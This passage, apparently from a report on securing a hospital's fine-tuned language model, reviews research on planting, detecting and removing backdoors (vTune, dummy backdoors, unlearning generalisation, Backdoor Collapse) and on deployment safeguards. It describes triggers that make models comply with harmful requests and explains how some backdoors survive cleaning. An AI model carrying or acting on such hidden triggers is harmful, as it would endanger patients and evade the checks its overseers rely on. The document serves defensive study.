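The hospital might instead supply its own data and pay the provider to fine-tune a model on it. A dishonest provider could save money by returning the base model unchanged. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing for this with a harmless backdoor that the customer plants.

The customer picks a small share of the training examples, typically 0.5 per cent, and makes altered copies. Each copy has the same unusual phrase at the end of the prompt and an equally unusual signature at the start of the answer. After training, the customer sends prompts with the phrase and counts how often the signature appears. Let \(p\) be an upper bound on the chance that a provider could produce the signature by guessing. The chance of at least \(k\) signatures in \(N\) prompts is then at most

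\[
\sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} p^i (1-p)^{N-i}.
\]

With \(N = 50\), \(k = 5\) and \(p = 10^{-9}\), this is about \(2 \times 10^{-39}\).

Zhang and colleagues obtained values around \(10^{-40}\) on seven datasets, including one of medical questions, and found that about ten queries were enough for a check. The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, where every signature appeared. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious patterns, it failed to find the added examples in any dataset of 1,000 or more examples.

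The test shows that the provider trained on at least some of the customer's data, but not how long the training ran or which method the provider used. In the main experiments, the test required only a tenth of the signatures to appear. If the dataset contained 50 altered examples, a provider that trained on a random tenth of it would have a better than even chance of including at least five of them. In one of the experiments, five were enough for the model to learn the signature.

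vTune does not test whether a model is safe. A provider could train on all of the hospital's data, add 250 poisoned examples and still pass. The hospital would also have to remember that it planted a backdoor in its own model, which a scanner might report. That backdoor could help to test the scanner, because a scanner that misses the known phrase would probably miss a similar unknown one.

### Can cleaning replace verification?

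If the hospital cannot rule out a backdoor, it could try to remove any that exists. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* that backdoors with the same aim shift a model's activations in similar directions, even if their triggers differ. In their method, the recipient plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond properly when that trigger appears. Because the two backdoors affect activations similarly, this training also weakens the unknown one.

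They tested the method on backdoors that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a certain sentence structure. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests the model did not refuse after each treatment. CROW trains neighbouring layers to have similar activations, and BEEAR trains the model to resist changes in its activations that would produce harmful answers.

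| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| Training on refusals | 58 | 88 | 24 |
| Deleting half of the adapter's weights | 75 | 92 | 71 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 83 | 88 | 69 |
| CROW | 76 | 91 | 77 |
| BEEAR | 8 | 59 | 16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1 | 7 | 2 |

BEEAR's best result came with a drop in the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left the Llama model about as helpful as before but lowered the Mistral models' scores from about 4.6 to 4.1. Each percentage comes from a single run of 99 requests, with refusals counted by keyword, so small differences mean little.

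The defender has to know what the attacker wants. When the dummy backdoor made a model insult its users, removing it had almost no effect on a backdoor for harmful requests. The hospital would have to guess whether its dummy backdoor should make the model miss allergies, give wrong doses or favour certain drugs. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several dummy backdoors together, but they haven't shown that this works or tested the method against attackers who know about it.

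In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) examined more varied behaviours. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did removing a backdoor that changed the text to capitals or lower case. But a backdoor that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor.

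Removing one backdoor suppressed a second only if it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the second directly. The second backdoor kept working until the two changes were similar enough, then failed abruptly. All the triggers were sequences of three uncommon words, so some of the effect may come from the model learning to ignore such sequences in general.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, report that a related method needs no knowledge of the trigger and reduces the average attack success rate to 4.41 per cent, while keeping the model's general performance within 0.5 per cent of the original. A backdoor could still survive intact despite this low average. Even if every backdoor's success rate fell to 4.41 per cent, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

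The hospital's main obstacle is confirming that the cleaning worked. Researchers can measure what remains of a backdoor because they know its trigger. The hospital could check only that its dummy trigger had stopped working, but Bouger and colleagues found that one backdoor can disappear while another survives.

Cleaning is also further training, which could trigger a behaviour designed to appear after an update. The cleaned file no longer matches the provider's signature, so the hospital would have to sign its own version and repeat the other checks. Cleaning may still be a worthwhile precaution for a model of this size, but a successful run is weak evidence that the model is safe. If the hospital has the training data, retraining from a trusted base model is a better use of the same effort.

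### Updates and permissions

According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and again after each update. For the hospital, updates include compressing the weights, adding an adapter or training on new records. The hospital should also compare each new version with the last approved one, because the differences between them contain only the latest changes and should be easier to interpret.

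Microsoft's other recommendations limit the damage a compromised model can do. An agent should have only the permissions it needs, run any code it writes in an isolated environment, and have restricted access to outside networks. A person should approve actions with serious consequences. The hospital's model only needs to read records and write drafts, so it doesn't need permission to order medicines, send messages or connect to the internet.

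Ordinary software can compare each draft summary with the allergies and prescriptions in the patient's record. It would catch a missing allergy whether a backdoor or a mistake caused it, even if nobody knew the trigger. A probe that monitors the model's activations could add a check. A clinician should then approve the summary, although busy staff may miss a plausible error.

The preference for one company's drugs could pass all these checks, because each recommendation might be medically acceptable. It would be easier to see across thousands of patients, so the hospital should record how often the model recommends each drug and compare the figures with its clinicians' earlier choices and with what another supplier's model recommends for the same cases.
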